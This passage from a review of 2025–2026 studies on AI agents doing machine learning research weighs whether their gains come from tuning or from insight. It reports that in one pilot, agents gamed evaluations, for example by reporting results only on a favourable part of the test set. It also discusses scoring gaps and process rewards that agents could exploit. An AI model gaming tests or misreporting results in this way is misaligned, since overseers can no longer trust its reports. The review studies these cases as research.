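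The proposals became much more alike. On NanoGPT, Si and colleagues counted how often two well-known, easy-to-code ideas appeared. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm; both are standard ways to keep the numbers inside a network at a stable scale. The other keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, which resembles ensembling. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end.

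The model's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, though its descriptions of the ideas stayed about the same length. Training probably discouraged long reasoning along with the complicated, failure-prone ideas it led to.

This is the clearest case of diversity collapse in a research task, and the average-reward argument predicts it. But the setup made collapse likely, because the model answered the same question every time and never saw the results of earlier ideas. Training could improve its reward only by shifting probability towards answers that had worked. The models in the search experiments could read earlier results and build on them, and they were much stronger to begin with.

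### Three failed remedies and a more successful one

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the training, all on the mathematics problem, and stopped each early when they saw no clear benefit.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt | No significant improvement in the early rounds |
| Add a reward for longer output, capped at 0.3 | Reasoning no longer got shorter, but the total reward did not rise |
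| Subtract a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round | Ideas stayed varied and the reward rose, but hardly more than in the main run |

The penalty shows that a developer can preserve variety without getting better ideas. It measured only overlap in wording, so a poor idea in new words could avoid it as easily as a good one. The runs were too short to show whether the extra variety would have helped later.

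*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) encouraged variety in a different way, with better results. A model with seven billion parameters was trained on three Kaggle tasks (spotting insults, identifying authors and predicting which requests for pizza would succeed). The training method, ExIt, saves the model's earlier programs and uses them as starting points for new ones. It favours starting points from which some attempts do well and others badly, since the model still has something to learn from these. The model is prompted to improve on the earlier program, sometimes by taking a very different approach.

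ExIt also measures how far each program is from its group's average, using a model that turns code into a list of numbers. It multiplies the attempt's advantage by that distance, so it reinforces unusual programs more when they score well and discourages them more when they fail. Si and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, favoured unfamiliar wording whether or not the idea worked.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trained models on three other Kaggle tasks, with 16 rounds of revision for each. The next table gives their normalised scores, averaged over three training runs.

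| Training | Score on the three new tasks | Gain during the 16 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| GRPO with selected starting points | 53.0 | 11.9 |
| As above, with requests for improvement | 47.8 | 9.4 |
| As above, with requests for different approaches | 57.3 | 10.1 |
| Full method, with the distance bonus | 58.6 | 8.4 |

Ordinary GRPO made by far the biggest difference. Training on three tasks raised the model from almost complete failure to a reasonable score on three others, which suggests that it learned a general skill, most likely how to write a machine learning program that runs. The measures to encourage variety added roughly another ten points. This advantage was already present in the first drafts, since the last column shows that the full method gained slightly less from revision than ordinary GRPO.

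Varied practice also helped during training. The model couldn't learn the pizza task when it practised that task alone, but could when it practised the other two tasks at the same time. However, Jiang and colleagues measured variety by the distance between programs, and two programs can have very different code but use the same familiar techniques.

### Practice on many tasks

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters on a larger set of nine machine learning tasks. They first taught it by example to propose a wider range of actions, then rewarded individual steps instead of whole runs, which made collecting experience faster. They report that the trained model generalised to other tasks and performed about as well as agents built on much larger models, including GPT-5.

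Zhou and colleagues went furthest, with 848 artificial tasks that a team of language models derived from 60 Kaggle contests. Each task contains a hidden rule. In one, the agent must classify road damage in 147 generated images. The amount of edge and contrast in an image determines how severe the damage is, and motion blur hides some of it. A reward for solving such a task could encourage an agent to look for the rule, but a general-purpose image classifier may recover enough of it to score well.

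The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, none of which had been used to create the practice tasks. The number of tasks with a medal rose from three to five for the 8-billion-parameter model, from four to five for the 14-billion model, and from three to six for the 30-billion model. These differences are small, but all three models improved. Much of the largest model's improvement was in reliability, with valid submissions rising from 15 to 22. The smallest model won more medals with one fewer valid submission, so its gain can't come from reliability alone.

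The improvement partly carried over to other programs for running the agent. The largest model went from four medals to six with AIRA, a tree-search program that the models had not practised with, but stayed at three with AIDE. On 62 further Kaggle tasks with a third program, its average standing against human competitors improved by 32% and its rate of valid submissions by 18%, so fewer failures probably explain a good part of the gain in standing too.

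Zhou and colleagues also trained models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original contests. This worked less well than training on scores, and the results depended more on the surrounding program. On the 62 further tasks, the largest model trained this way made valid submissions 17.7% of the time, down from 71.0% before training. In *MLExpert*, though, imitation produced most of the agent's gain on mathematics problems, so its value seems to depend on the examples and on how closely later tasks resemble them.

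The reward in these experiments reached a maximum of 1.0, which an agent collected in parts:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct format for its reasoning | 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Better than the median score | 0.1 |
| Bronze level | 0.2 |
| Silver level | 0.2 |
| Gold level | 0.1 |

To test whether the intermediate rewards mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained other models with rewards of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold. The largest model then won three medals instead of six, no more than it won without training. With such a high threshold, most groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce. Each group here had only four attempts, so if one attempt in 20 reaches gold, 81% of groups contain no gold.

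Medals can't show whether an agent won by grinding or by working out something about the data. Success on unfamiliar tasks is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of its practice tasks. But cross-validation, gradient boosting and careful error checking would help in almost any Kaggle contest, so this kind of transfer is compatible with the critics' view.

### Rewarding results per second

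A developer can also change what counts as a good result. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model with four billion parameters to get as much reward as possible from each second of computing. Their method estimates how much reward a second is worth and subtracts that cost from the score:

relative reward = score − (reward per second × running time)

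Suppose each second of running time lowers the relative reward by 0.02. A program that scores 0.80 in 13 seconds then gets 0.54, and one that scores 0.75 in 5 seconds gets 0.65, so training favours the faster program. With this formula alone, a program that crashes immediately would get 0, which is better than the −0.20 for a program that scores 0.80 in 50 seconds. To prevent this, Tian and Yang counted every failure as taking the full time limit and added a penalty of 10.

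The researchers compared the new reward with ordinary training on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, using the same time budget. The new reward did 19.2% better on average across 20 of the tasks, excluding those with the largest and smallest improvements. One task was to identify who wrote horror stories. The ordinary model combined two kinds of features and trained 1,200 decision trees, reaching an error of 0.727 in 13 seconds. The model trained with the new reward used simple text counts with logistic regression, reaching an error of 0.469 in 5 seconds. The simpler program's better result is a useful engineering lesson, but it involves no new idea about the writers.

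Tian and Yang also trained the model on the NanoGPT speedrun. The small model described changes in words, and a frontier model wrote the code. At the end of the time budget, prediction error was below the target of 3.28 with both the new reward and ordinary training, but the margin was 85.7% larger with the new reward. In the example they show, the model proposed faster code for the repeated calculation inside Muon, an existing method, and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, which is a standard setting.

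### The size and scope of the experiments

The next table compares the main training studies. "New tasks" means tasks that the model had not practised.

| Study | Size of trained model (parameters) | Practice | Test on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 12 Kaggle tasks, one copy each | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | 9 machine learning tasks | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 Kaggle tasks together | 3 Kaggle tasks |
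| Si and colleagues | 30 billion | 2 research problems, one prompt each | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8, 14 and 30 billion | 848 artificial tasks | 84 Kaggle tasks |
| Tian and Yang | 4 billion | 22 Kaggle tasks and NanoGPT | No |

All of these models are small or medium-sized, and several could hardly complete a Kaggle task before training. Such models gain the most reward by learning to avoid crashes, so the results are most informative about the early stage of learning. A frontier model that already writes working code nearly every time would gain little from becoming more reliable. Training might instead favour better ideas or more thorough tuning, but these experiments can't show which.

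The studies that tested models on new tasks had trained them on Kaggle-style work, while Si and colleagues used open-ended problems with one prompt each. None of the studies in the table trained one model on many open-ended research problems and then examined the ideas it proposed for a new one. That experiment would address the dispute more directly, but it would take a lot of computing power, given how many processors a single round on NanoGPT required.

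In every study, the developers also supplied the dataset and the measure, so the results contain no test of choice of direction.

### Rewards for the process

If a score leaves out how an agent reached its result, a developer could reward good working habits directly. The developer usually writes a list of criteria (a rubric), such as "try at least one stronger type of model before stopping", and has another model check whether the agent meets them.

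In *ADAPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested such a rubric as advice to an agent during its work, without training the agent on it. They collected past runs on 38 Kaggle contests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 identify habits that separated each task's highest-ranking attempts from its lowest-ranking ones. This produced 17 criteria, and they added two about the use of earlier attempts. While a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters worked on a task, Claude checked its progress at regular intervals, ran its own tests on the files and reported which criteria the agent was failing.

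Some of these checks caught errors that the agent's own record did not show. On a speech recognition task, a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". Claude noticed that every clip had identical predicted probabilities and traced the cause.

The next table gives the average leaderboard percentile for the best of five attempts.

| Setup | 38 easier contests | 54 harder contests |
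|---|---|---|
| Fresh start for every attempt | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Files kept between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Files kept, with a model that judges each step | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| Files kept, with ADAPRA's rubric and checks | 69.0 | 36.1 |

Most of the gain on the easier contests came from letting the agent keep its files, while most of the gain on the harder ones came from the rubric. Judging each step as correct or incorrect was worse than giving no advice, so process feedback doesn't always help. The rubric's measured effect also includes outside help, because Claude suggested fixes as well as naming failures.

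The content of the rubric matters more for the dispute than the size of the gain. Among the criteria that agents failed most often, one calls for a greater variety of models and more ensembling, which is a competition habit. Another calls for a change of approach after a series of near-identical experiments, which would help any researcher. Competition habits are to be expected in the rubric because Naik and colleagues derived the criteria from what separates high and low places on Kaggle. Such a rubric can make an agent a more careful competitor, but Kaggle places provide no information about habits that produce knowledge without raising the rank.

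Naik and colleagues propose training the agent on this feedback as a next step. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) also did no training, but their results in *GRACE-DS* give a reason for caution. Their reward weights predictive performance at 55%, following a plan at 15%, and the quality of the code and procedure at 30%, then subtracts any penalties. They tested eight language models on ten prediction tasks and measured final quality separately on hidden data, with 0 for a trivial solution and 1 for a reference solution.

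In two experiments, Tsymbalov and colleagues told the agents to maximise the process reward. It rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while quality on the hidden data fell by 0.050 and 0.039. These agents had no practice at raising the reward, but a model trained on it would get thousands of attempts to find behaviour that satisfies the checks, whether or not that behaviour improves the predictions.

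## When agents raise a score, where do the gains come from?

Training on experiments is expensive, so most of the models in the studies above were small. Testing a finished frontier model costs less. Several teams have given such models a score to raise, without updating their weights, and recorded what the models did.

These tests show which changes a model already tends to propose and which of those raise the score most. Training on the score would start from those tendencies and reinforce whichever changes raised it. The tests don't show how far the tendencies would shift over thousands of rewarded attempts, or where they came from. Developers have already trained these models with rewards of their own, mostly undisclosed, so a preference for tuning could come from that training or from the human code the models learned from.

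### Twenty scientific benchmarks

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. The tasks include finding dead trees in aerial photographs, forecasting forest carbon and predicting the octane rating of fuel mixtures.

For each task, the team first reproduced the best published model. An agent then received the paper, code and training data, and had 12 hours on eight graphics processors to improve the result. It had no access to the test data. A second agent scored the final model, and a third checked the full record of the run for cheating. The team added these precautions after a pilot study with the original code, in which agents gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks. For example, they reported results only for a favourable part of the test set. In the main runs, the auditing agents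 found no cheating.

At least one agent beat the starting model on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8%, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, by 4.4%. These averages depend heavily on a few benchmarks. Two of the 20, on electricity grids and images of Mars, account for more than half of Opus's total, and its median improvement was 5.6%.

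Zhong and colleagues sorted the agents' changes into seven categories, and a task can count under more than one. Opus tuned hyperparameters in 56% of the tasks, Gemini in 48% and Codex in 44%. Opus also changed the model's architecture in 44%. The architecture changes were mostly familiar, such as a deeper network or a larger pretrained component, and few changes used anything specific to the scientific problem. The team concludes that the gains came almost entirely from standard engineering, not research insight.

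The models were also poor at judging originality. Claude repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, although this method of lowering the learning rate along a smooth curve has long been standard.

The agents tried a range of ideas early in a run, but once something worked, they mostly tried different learning rates and random seeds for it and averaged the resulting models. On the forest task, Opus ended with an ensemble of 14 models of the original type, which cut the error from 0.604 to 0.515.

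No human researchers attempted the tasks, so nobody knows whether a scientist with the same 12 hours would have worked differently. The models also date from early 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

### How much tuning alone achieved

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the gains came from tuning by running a control on six benchmarks. Opus had the same time and hardware but could change only the settings that the starting code exposed, and a search algorithm picked the values. If the gains came from tuning, this restricted agent should have matched them.

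| Benchmark | Average gain with full freedom (four runs) | Gain with tuning only | Starting model already tuned by its creators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| DNA activity | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| Dark-matter signals | 7.5% | 3.5% | No |
| Chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Electricity grids | 47.9% | 4.6% | Yes |

An agent allowed only to tune recovered nearly half of Opus's gain on two of the six benchmarks, but only about a tenth on the three where Opus improved most. How often an agent tunes is therefore a poor guide to how much tuning contributes. Opus used tuning in more tasks than architecture changes, but most of its improvement on the six benchmarks came from changes the tuning-only agent was not allowed to make.

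Those changes aren't necessarily insights. On the Mars images, Opus raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the network that locates objects with another well-known one, Faster R-CNN. The choice was sensible but required no hypothesis about Mars.

The pattern may also reflect how much tuning the original researchers had done, which the last column lists. On the three benchmarks where tuning recovered about a tenth, they had already run a hyperparameter search, so they had probably collected much of the available gain. On the two where it recovered nearly half, they had used fixed settings. Six benchmarks are too few to establish this, but the result of any tuning-only control depends on how well tuned the starting point was.

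Across the six benchmarks, agents with full freedom improved results about seven times as much as agents in the tuning-only control. A reward proportional to improvement would therefore not teach a model to rely on tuning alone, which gives some support to those who defend training on experimental results.

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, used a similar control on small language models. An agent running GPT-5.4 made about 100 changes in sequence to a training program, with five minutes of training after each. In some runs the agent could change anything, and in others Wijaya forbade changes to the network's architecture. Tuning's share of the improvement is then

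(starting error − error with tuning only) / (starting error − error with full freedom)

On English web text, the error fell from 1.153 to 1.147 with tuning only and to 1.123 with full freedom. Tuning accounted for 19% of the improvement and architecture for the other 81%. On molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, tuning's share was 151%, which means that agents did worse when they could also change the architecture. This was probably because each experiment on architecture left one fewer for tuning. On protein sequences, the differences were too small to judge.

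The same agent, under the same rules, thus gained mostly from architecture on one kind of data and entirely from tuning on another. A single percentage for all agents would hide this difference. The formula also counts the gain from tuning first and assigns only the remainder to architecture, so it can't properly divide a gain that needs both, such as one from a deeper network that works only with a lower learning rate.

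### Asking for bolder ideas

Zhong and colleagues next tried to change the agents' behaviour with written instructions. They gave the agents three documents:

- The first tells the agent to act as a "crazy research scientist" who disdains tuning. Before touching the code, it must commission four literature reviews, then divide its ideas into ambitious and safe ones and run the ambitious ones first.
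- The second covers practical matters, such as keeping every processor busy and finding out why an experiment failed before abandoning it.
- The third is an hourly checklist. One question asks whether an expert in the field would find the current work interesting.

With these instructions, Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. Codex's average gain rose from 4.4% to 8.1%, and it did better on 12.

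The weights did not change, so the models were already capable of this better work but did not do it by default. A developer could use such instructions during training so that models make ambitious attempts often enough to earn rewards.

The forest task shows the difference. The original model forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in to make the next. Opus, when given the instructions, switched to a design that predicts the whole series at once. The new design had an error of 0.391, compared with 0.515 for the 14-model ensemble, and took less than 6 hours of processor time to train instead of 49. It also made predictions about 500 times as fast as the original. Even so, the final version was an ensemble of eight models.

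The team tested the three documents only as a set, so part of the gain may come from busier processors. They also wrote the documents after studying the agents' failures on these same benchmarks, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They report that most of the gains with the instructions still came from engineering.

### The electricity grid

The clearest candidate for an insight comes from the benchmark on electricity grids. The task is to predict the voltages throughout a grid from the power that enters and leaves it. Kirchhoff's laws require the power at every node to balance, so anyone can check a prediction without knowing the right answer:

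mismatch = | power generated − power used − power sent out along the lines |

Suppose a node generates 100 megawatts and its customers use 60, so 40 should leave along the lines. If the predicted voltages imply that only 37 do, 3 megawatts are unaccounted for. The score is an average of such mismatches, in the benchmark's own units.

| Version | Average mismatch | Reduction | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
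| Starting model | 0.39 | | |
| Opus | 0.14 | 64.4% | Added the squared mismatch to the training target, raised one weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and changed the learning-rate schedule |
| Opus with instructions | 0.04 | 91.0% | Made the mismatch the main training target and corrected each prediction afterwards |

The starting model learned from grids with known voltages. Without the instructions, Opus kept that approach and added the mismatch as a second target. With the instructions, it reasoned that the model could be trained on the physical law alone, without known voltages. A program can also use the law to improve a finished prediction, by repeatedly calculating the mismatch and adjusting the voltages to reduce it. If the neural network's first guess is good, this takes few repetitions.

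In their main text, Zhong and colleagues present the simpler version's 64.4% gain as an example of what agents achieve by default, and they describe the default gains as engineering. But in an appendix, they call the same change to the training target a "domain insight". Opus reached it in two of four runs, which gained about 65%, while the other two gained about 30%.

The 91.0% is also partly due to a gap in the scoring. The benchmark's purpose is to find answers quickly, but the score ignores running time, so the extra time taken by the correction steps did not count. The grids are small enough for a conventional solver to find the exact answer, so an agent could have discarded the neural network, called the solver and received a nearly perfect score.

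To rule out the shortcut, the team built a harder version with a grid of 2,000 nodes and a penalty for slow answers, and gave the agents three days. Codex with the instructions cut the mismatch by 99.5%. It used the network's prediction as a starting point and ran between zero and four correction steps for each case, depending on how bad the prediction was. A standard solver takes up to 50. The idea therefore still worked on this version. Opus cut the mismatch by 88%, but after the first 12 hours it mostly adjusted learning rates.

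Extra time didn't generally help. On the forest task, Codex spent its three days building a large ensemble from 1,449 candidate sets of predictions. Validation error fell by 37%, but test error was 25% higher than the starting model's. Zhong and colleagues blame overfitting, though their table reports the ensemble's validation error but a single model's test error.

### Ten thousand choices from a menu

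Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what agents do. Two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments in 27 days on recognising collisions and near misses in dashcam videos. Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores and hyperparameters only 6%.

The agents chose from a menu. It offered six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers), five encoders that combine the frames over time, four ways of summarising the result, three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings:

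6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 300 = 108,000 configurations

The agents also set continuous values such as the learning rate. To divide up the variance, Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variation between the groups' average scores / total variation

This number depends on how much the options on the menu differ, so one bad option can make it high even if the agent and its tuning stay the same. Suppose agents try two backbones equally often, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.55, and tuning spreads scores around each average with a standard deviation of 0.04. The variance between the backbones is 0.175², or 0.0306, and the variance from tuning is 0.0016, so architecture explains 95% of the total. If the weaker backbone averaged 0.88 instead, architecture would explain only 6%.

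Li's menu included some bad options. The best configuration used V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, and scored 0.9245. One of the backbones pretrained on still images never scored above 0.556. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, encoder choice explained only 3.5% of the variance. Most of the 94% therefore reflects the single decision to use a video network for a video task. The 94% figure also comes from just 838 experiments, and it falls to 50% when the analysis uses ten experiments from each group.

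An agent can find the best item on a short list without any insight. Twenty random picks from six backbones have a 97% chance of including the best one. Li also trained 172 random configurations, and the best of them all used V-JEPA 2. To check the result on a second set of videos, Li ran 31 random configurations without an agent. Architecture still explained 75% of the variance, so a high share doesn't measure what an agent understood.

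Other results in the paper are better evidence for the agents. After 50 experiments, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choice. Both figures exceed the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best result overall, so the comparison needs caution. The agents also went beyond the original menu by combining the outputs of three backbones, and one such version ranked tenth. These results suggest that the agents have good judgement about known components.

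Human debugging also produced much of the progress. In about 8,975 experiments, faults in the code silently overrode part of the setup. For example, the program ignored the agents' choice of loss function and always summarised the frames the same way. The agents worked with configurations and scores and could not check whether the code did what they had asked. As people fixed four faults over three days, the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245.

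### Agents against tuning algorithms

Conventional tuning algorithms provide another comparison, because they have no knowledge of machine learning. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared them with LLMs on autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Each training run took five minutes, and every method had 24 hours of training time and three attempts with different random seeds.

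The tuning algorithms could change 14 settings. One of the algorithms, TPE, compares the settings of good and bad past runs and proposes values more typical of the good runs.

| Method | Could change | Average best error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
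| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Tuning algorithm combined with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Opus and TPE effectively tied. Their averages differ by 0.0002, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027 for Opus and 0.0019 for TPE. Opus therefore gained no more from being free to rewrite the training code than TPE did from carefully tuning 14 numbers and options. Because TPE did this without any ideas, reading Opus's edits isn't enough to credit the improvement to its ideas.

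The smaller Qwen model did worse than random search when it could change only the settings. It settled early on a narrow range of values and made tiny changes within that range, much as the agents in AGENT4SCI narrowed their search.

The best result came from a hybrid in which a tuning algorithm ran the search and, on 30% of the trials, passed its current estimates to a language model that could override the next proposal. In one trial with such a hybrid, the language model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a type of attention that needs less memory. Both changes applied useful but existing knowledge. When Qwen controlled 80% of the trials instead of 30%, the error rose to 0.9902. All of these results come from a single task.

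Some agents don't tune enough. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. The agents often stopped after a few working solutions, with time left and little tuning done. Telling them explicitly to tune improved the average score on seven of the nine tasks, in one case by 0.384.

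Fewer failures may explain much of that improvement. On the task with the 0.384 gain, only six of ten ordinary runs produced a valid submission, and those six averaged 0.969. If the four failures count as zero, the average across all ten is 0.581. Making all ten runs valid, with the same 0.969 average, would therefore raise the score by 0.388 without any better tuning. The same calculation closely matches the gains on three other tasks.

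Au and colleagues also found that agents analysed the data before building a model but made little use of the results. When the team put contrived findings in the prompt, the agents tended to ignore them. So a record full of charts and summary statistics is weak evidence that an agent based its next step on the data.

### Counting the proposals

Other studies classify what agents propose, whether or not it raises the score. According to *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 paper on MLGym, an early set of research tasks for agents, reported that improvements often came from better hyperparameters rather than new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. Ning, Li and colleagues' own study used newer agents that each specialised in a separate area, such as architecture, data or code speed.

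These agents ran 1,197 experiments on three problems without a person choosing or correcting any of them. They lowered the error in Parameter Golf by 0.81% compared with a leading public entry. They also raised a small language model's score on a set of standard tests by 38.7% and cut the time to train an image classifier by 4.59%.

Only 157 of the experiments, or 13.1%, belonged to the architecture speciality. Ning and colleagues call this a lower bound because other specialists sometimes rewrote the program too. They also say the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

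One example is hard to classify. An agent responsible for speed found that the language model's mix of short and long attention windows required slow code. It switched to a single window type that could use a faster routine, and later agents used the saved time to train on more text. The count by speciality doesn't list this change under architecture, although it changed how the network processes text. The agent also had a reason for the change, which timing the code could confirm.

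Agents also improved more when they could read the record of past experiments. In 200 experiments on Parameter Golf, they lowered the error by 0.73% with the record and by 0.33% without it. Each figure comes from one run, but the difference suggests that the agents learned from their results and weren't just guessing and using the scores to pick the best guesses.

The first version of *FML-bench*, from 2025, labelled each change as academic (new architectures, loss functions and training schemes) or engineering (tuning and repairs). The academic share ranged from 84% for AIDE with GPT-5 to 25% for the general coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.1. Claude Code completed only 7% of its planned steps on average, so its figure is based on few changes.

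A high academic share did not guarantee a better result. AIDE failed to beat the starting method on two of the eight problems, and Claude Code tied for the best score on one of them. AIDE also sometimes wrote a new component that the program never used, which a labeller who looks only at the proposed edit would count as an academic contribution.

The 2026 version of *FML-bench* no longer includes this share among its 12 measures of how agents work. Several of the new measures use the distance between programs, calculated by a model that turns code into numbers. Agents tended to do better when their code moved far from the starting program in a consistent direction. Measuring distance avoids judgements about what is academic, but a large rewrite with no idea behind it can also produce a long distance.

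### One edit, several labels

The studies disagree partly because they draw the line between tuning and method in different places and then measure different quantities.

| Study | Tuning or engineering | Method or insight | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, record of runs | All standard techniques, including new backbones | Changes based on the scientific problem | Share of tasks | Mostly engineering |
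| Zhong and colleagues, control | Settings exposed in the code | Any other change | Share of the gain | Tuning recovers from a tenth to nearly half |
| Wijaya | Learning rates, batch size and similar settings | Any change to the network | Share of the gain | 81% from architecture on English, none on molecules |
| Li | Everything except backbone and encoder | Choice of backbone and encoder | Share of the variance | 94% from architecture, or 50% with equal groups |
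| Ferreira and colleagues | 14 settings, including depth | Free editing of the training code | Final score | A tie between TPE and Opus |
| Ning and colleagues | Work outside the architecture speciality | Work within it | Share of experiments | At least 13.1% architecture |
| *FML-bench*, first version | Tuning and repairs | New architectures, losses and training schemes | Share of changes | 25% to 84% academic |

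Studies draw these boundaries differently. Ferreira and colleagues treat adding layers to a network as tuning, because depth is one of their 14 settings. Wijaya started from a smaller version of the same program and treats it as architecture. Under the rule that Si and colleagues used, it would be tuning if the program already had a setting for depth. That rule classed most ideas in their evolutionary search as algorithmic. The first *FML-bench* counts a new loss function as academic, but Li's calculation includes the choice of loss in the 6% for hyperparameters.

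Zhong et al. and Li differ more in how they describe their results than in what they found. In both studies, an agent made a large gain by replacing one standard component with a stronger one. Li calls this genuine architecture discovery, while Zhong et al. call it engineering.

How we classify an agent depends as much on what we measure as on how we label each experiment. Suppose an agent runs 99 tuning experiments that together produce 1% of the improvement, and one architecture change that produces the rest. Counting experiments would classify it as a tuner, even though nearly all of its improvement came from architecture. The share of the gain matters more for predicting the effect of training if the reward is proportional to the gain. But small, frequent successes would count for much more if the reward depended only on whether the score rose.

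None of these categories corresponds to research insight, which requires a tested explanation of why a change works and a result that holds in other settings. A learning rate could qualify if a theory predicted its value and the prediction held for larger models, but a new architecture does not qualify if an agent found it by trial and error and it works on only one dataset. Benchmarks such as MLS-Bench test whether methods carry over to other settings.

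An agent's reason for expecting a result needs a separate test, which is possible only if the agent writes the reason down before the experiment. Zhong and colleagues already require this for ambitious ideas, in the form "if X, then Y, because Z", and Ning and colleagues record a hypothesis with every experiment. An experimenter could sample these records, remove or vary the supposed cause in each, and count how often the effect disappears as the agent predicted.

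## Do score-driven agents find methods that work elsewhere?

A research insight has to hold beyond the setting that produced it. A higher score on one dataset can't establish that, because either a sound new method or a lucky learning rate can raise the score. In 2026, several teams built harder tests, in which an agent's change has to work on several datasets, beat published methods or do well on a measurement the agent never sees. Most results on these tests come from models older than the systems that proved famous theorems in autumn 2026, and those proofs are the best reason to expect newer models to do better.

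### Separating a method from a tuned instance

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) presents 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Each task asks an agent to improve one component of a system, such as the loss function used to train a language model. The agent receives working code for at least three published methods, including the best one the team could reproduce.

Lyu and colleagues closed off three other ways to raise the score:

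- They locked the training settings that all methods share, such as batch size and training time. An agent can change a setting only if it is part of the method, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers.
- Where an agent can alter the model itself, a program counts the trainable weights and rejects any submission above a limit.
- Every submission runs in at least three settings, which can be different datasets, simulated environments or model sizes.

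Agents need to edit enough of the code to express a new idea, but they find shortcuts if they can edit too much. The team made the editable part just large enough to hold every established method for the problem. They then rewrote each method within it and kept the task only if the methods reached their published performance. They also shrank experiments only as far as they could without changing the methods' published ranking. The preserved ranking is some evidence that results at the smaller size will hold at the original one, though a new method could behave differently.

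On each measure, the worst published method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For measures with no natural maximum, the formula can be written as

score = (3ᵗ − 1) / (3ᵗ + 1), where t = (result − worst) / (best − worst)

A method that beats the worst one by twice as much as the best published method does has t = 2 and scores 0.8. The task score is then the geometric mean across k settings:

task score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

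Suppose an agent's method scores 0.7 in two settings and 0.1 in the third. Its ordinary average is 0.5, the same as a method that matches the best published one in every setting. Its geometric mean is 0.37, and would be 0 if the method failed completely in the third setting. So an agent can't make up for failure in one setting by tuning harder in another.

### Agents and published methods

Lyu and colleagues gave each agent up to 20 actions per task, of which three could be test runs. The next table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, for models from late 2025 and early 2026.

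| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best published method | | 42.6 |

The published methods average less than 50 because often no single method is best on every measure in every setting. An agent that resubmitted the best published method unchanged would also have scored about 42.6. So the agents' attempts at new methods were, on average, worse than the code they had been given.

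Despite the overall average, at least one agent scored higher than the best published methods in four of the 12 areas. The largest lead was in optimization and theory, where Opus scored 50.1, compared with 41.3 for the published methods.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) took five papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences and removed each paper's own method, but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison. It then asked agents to find something better than the older methods. An agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in one of 15 runs.

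In that run, the agent worked on explaining a model's predictions about time series, and its average score was higher than the deleted method's. It beat the best older method by 31% on one of the task's two measures but was 8% worse on the other.

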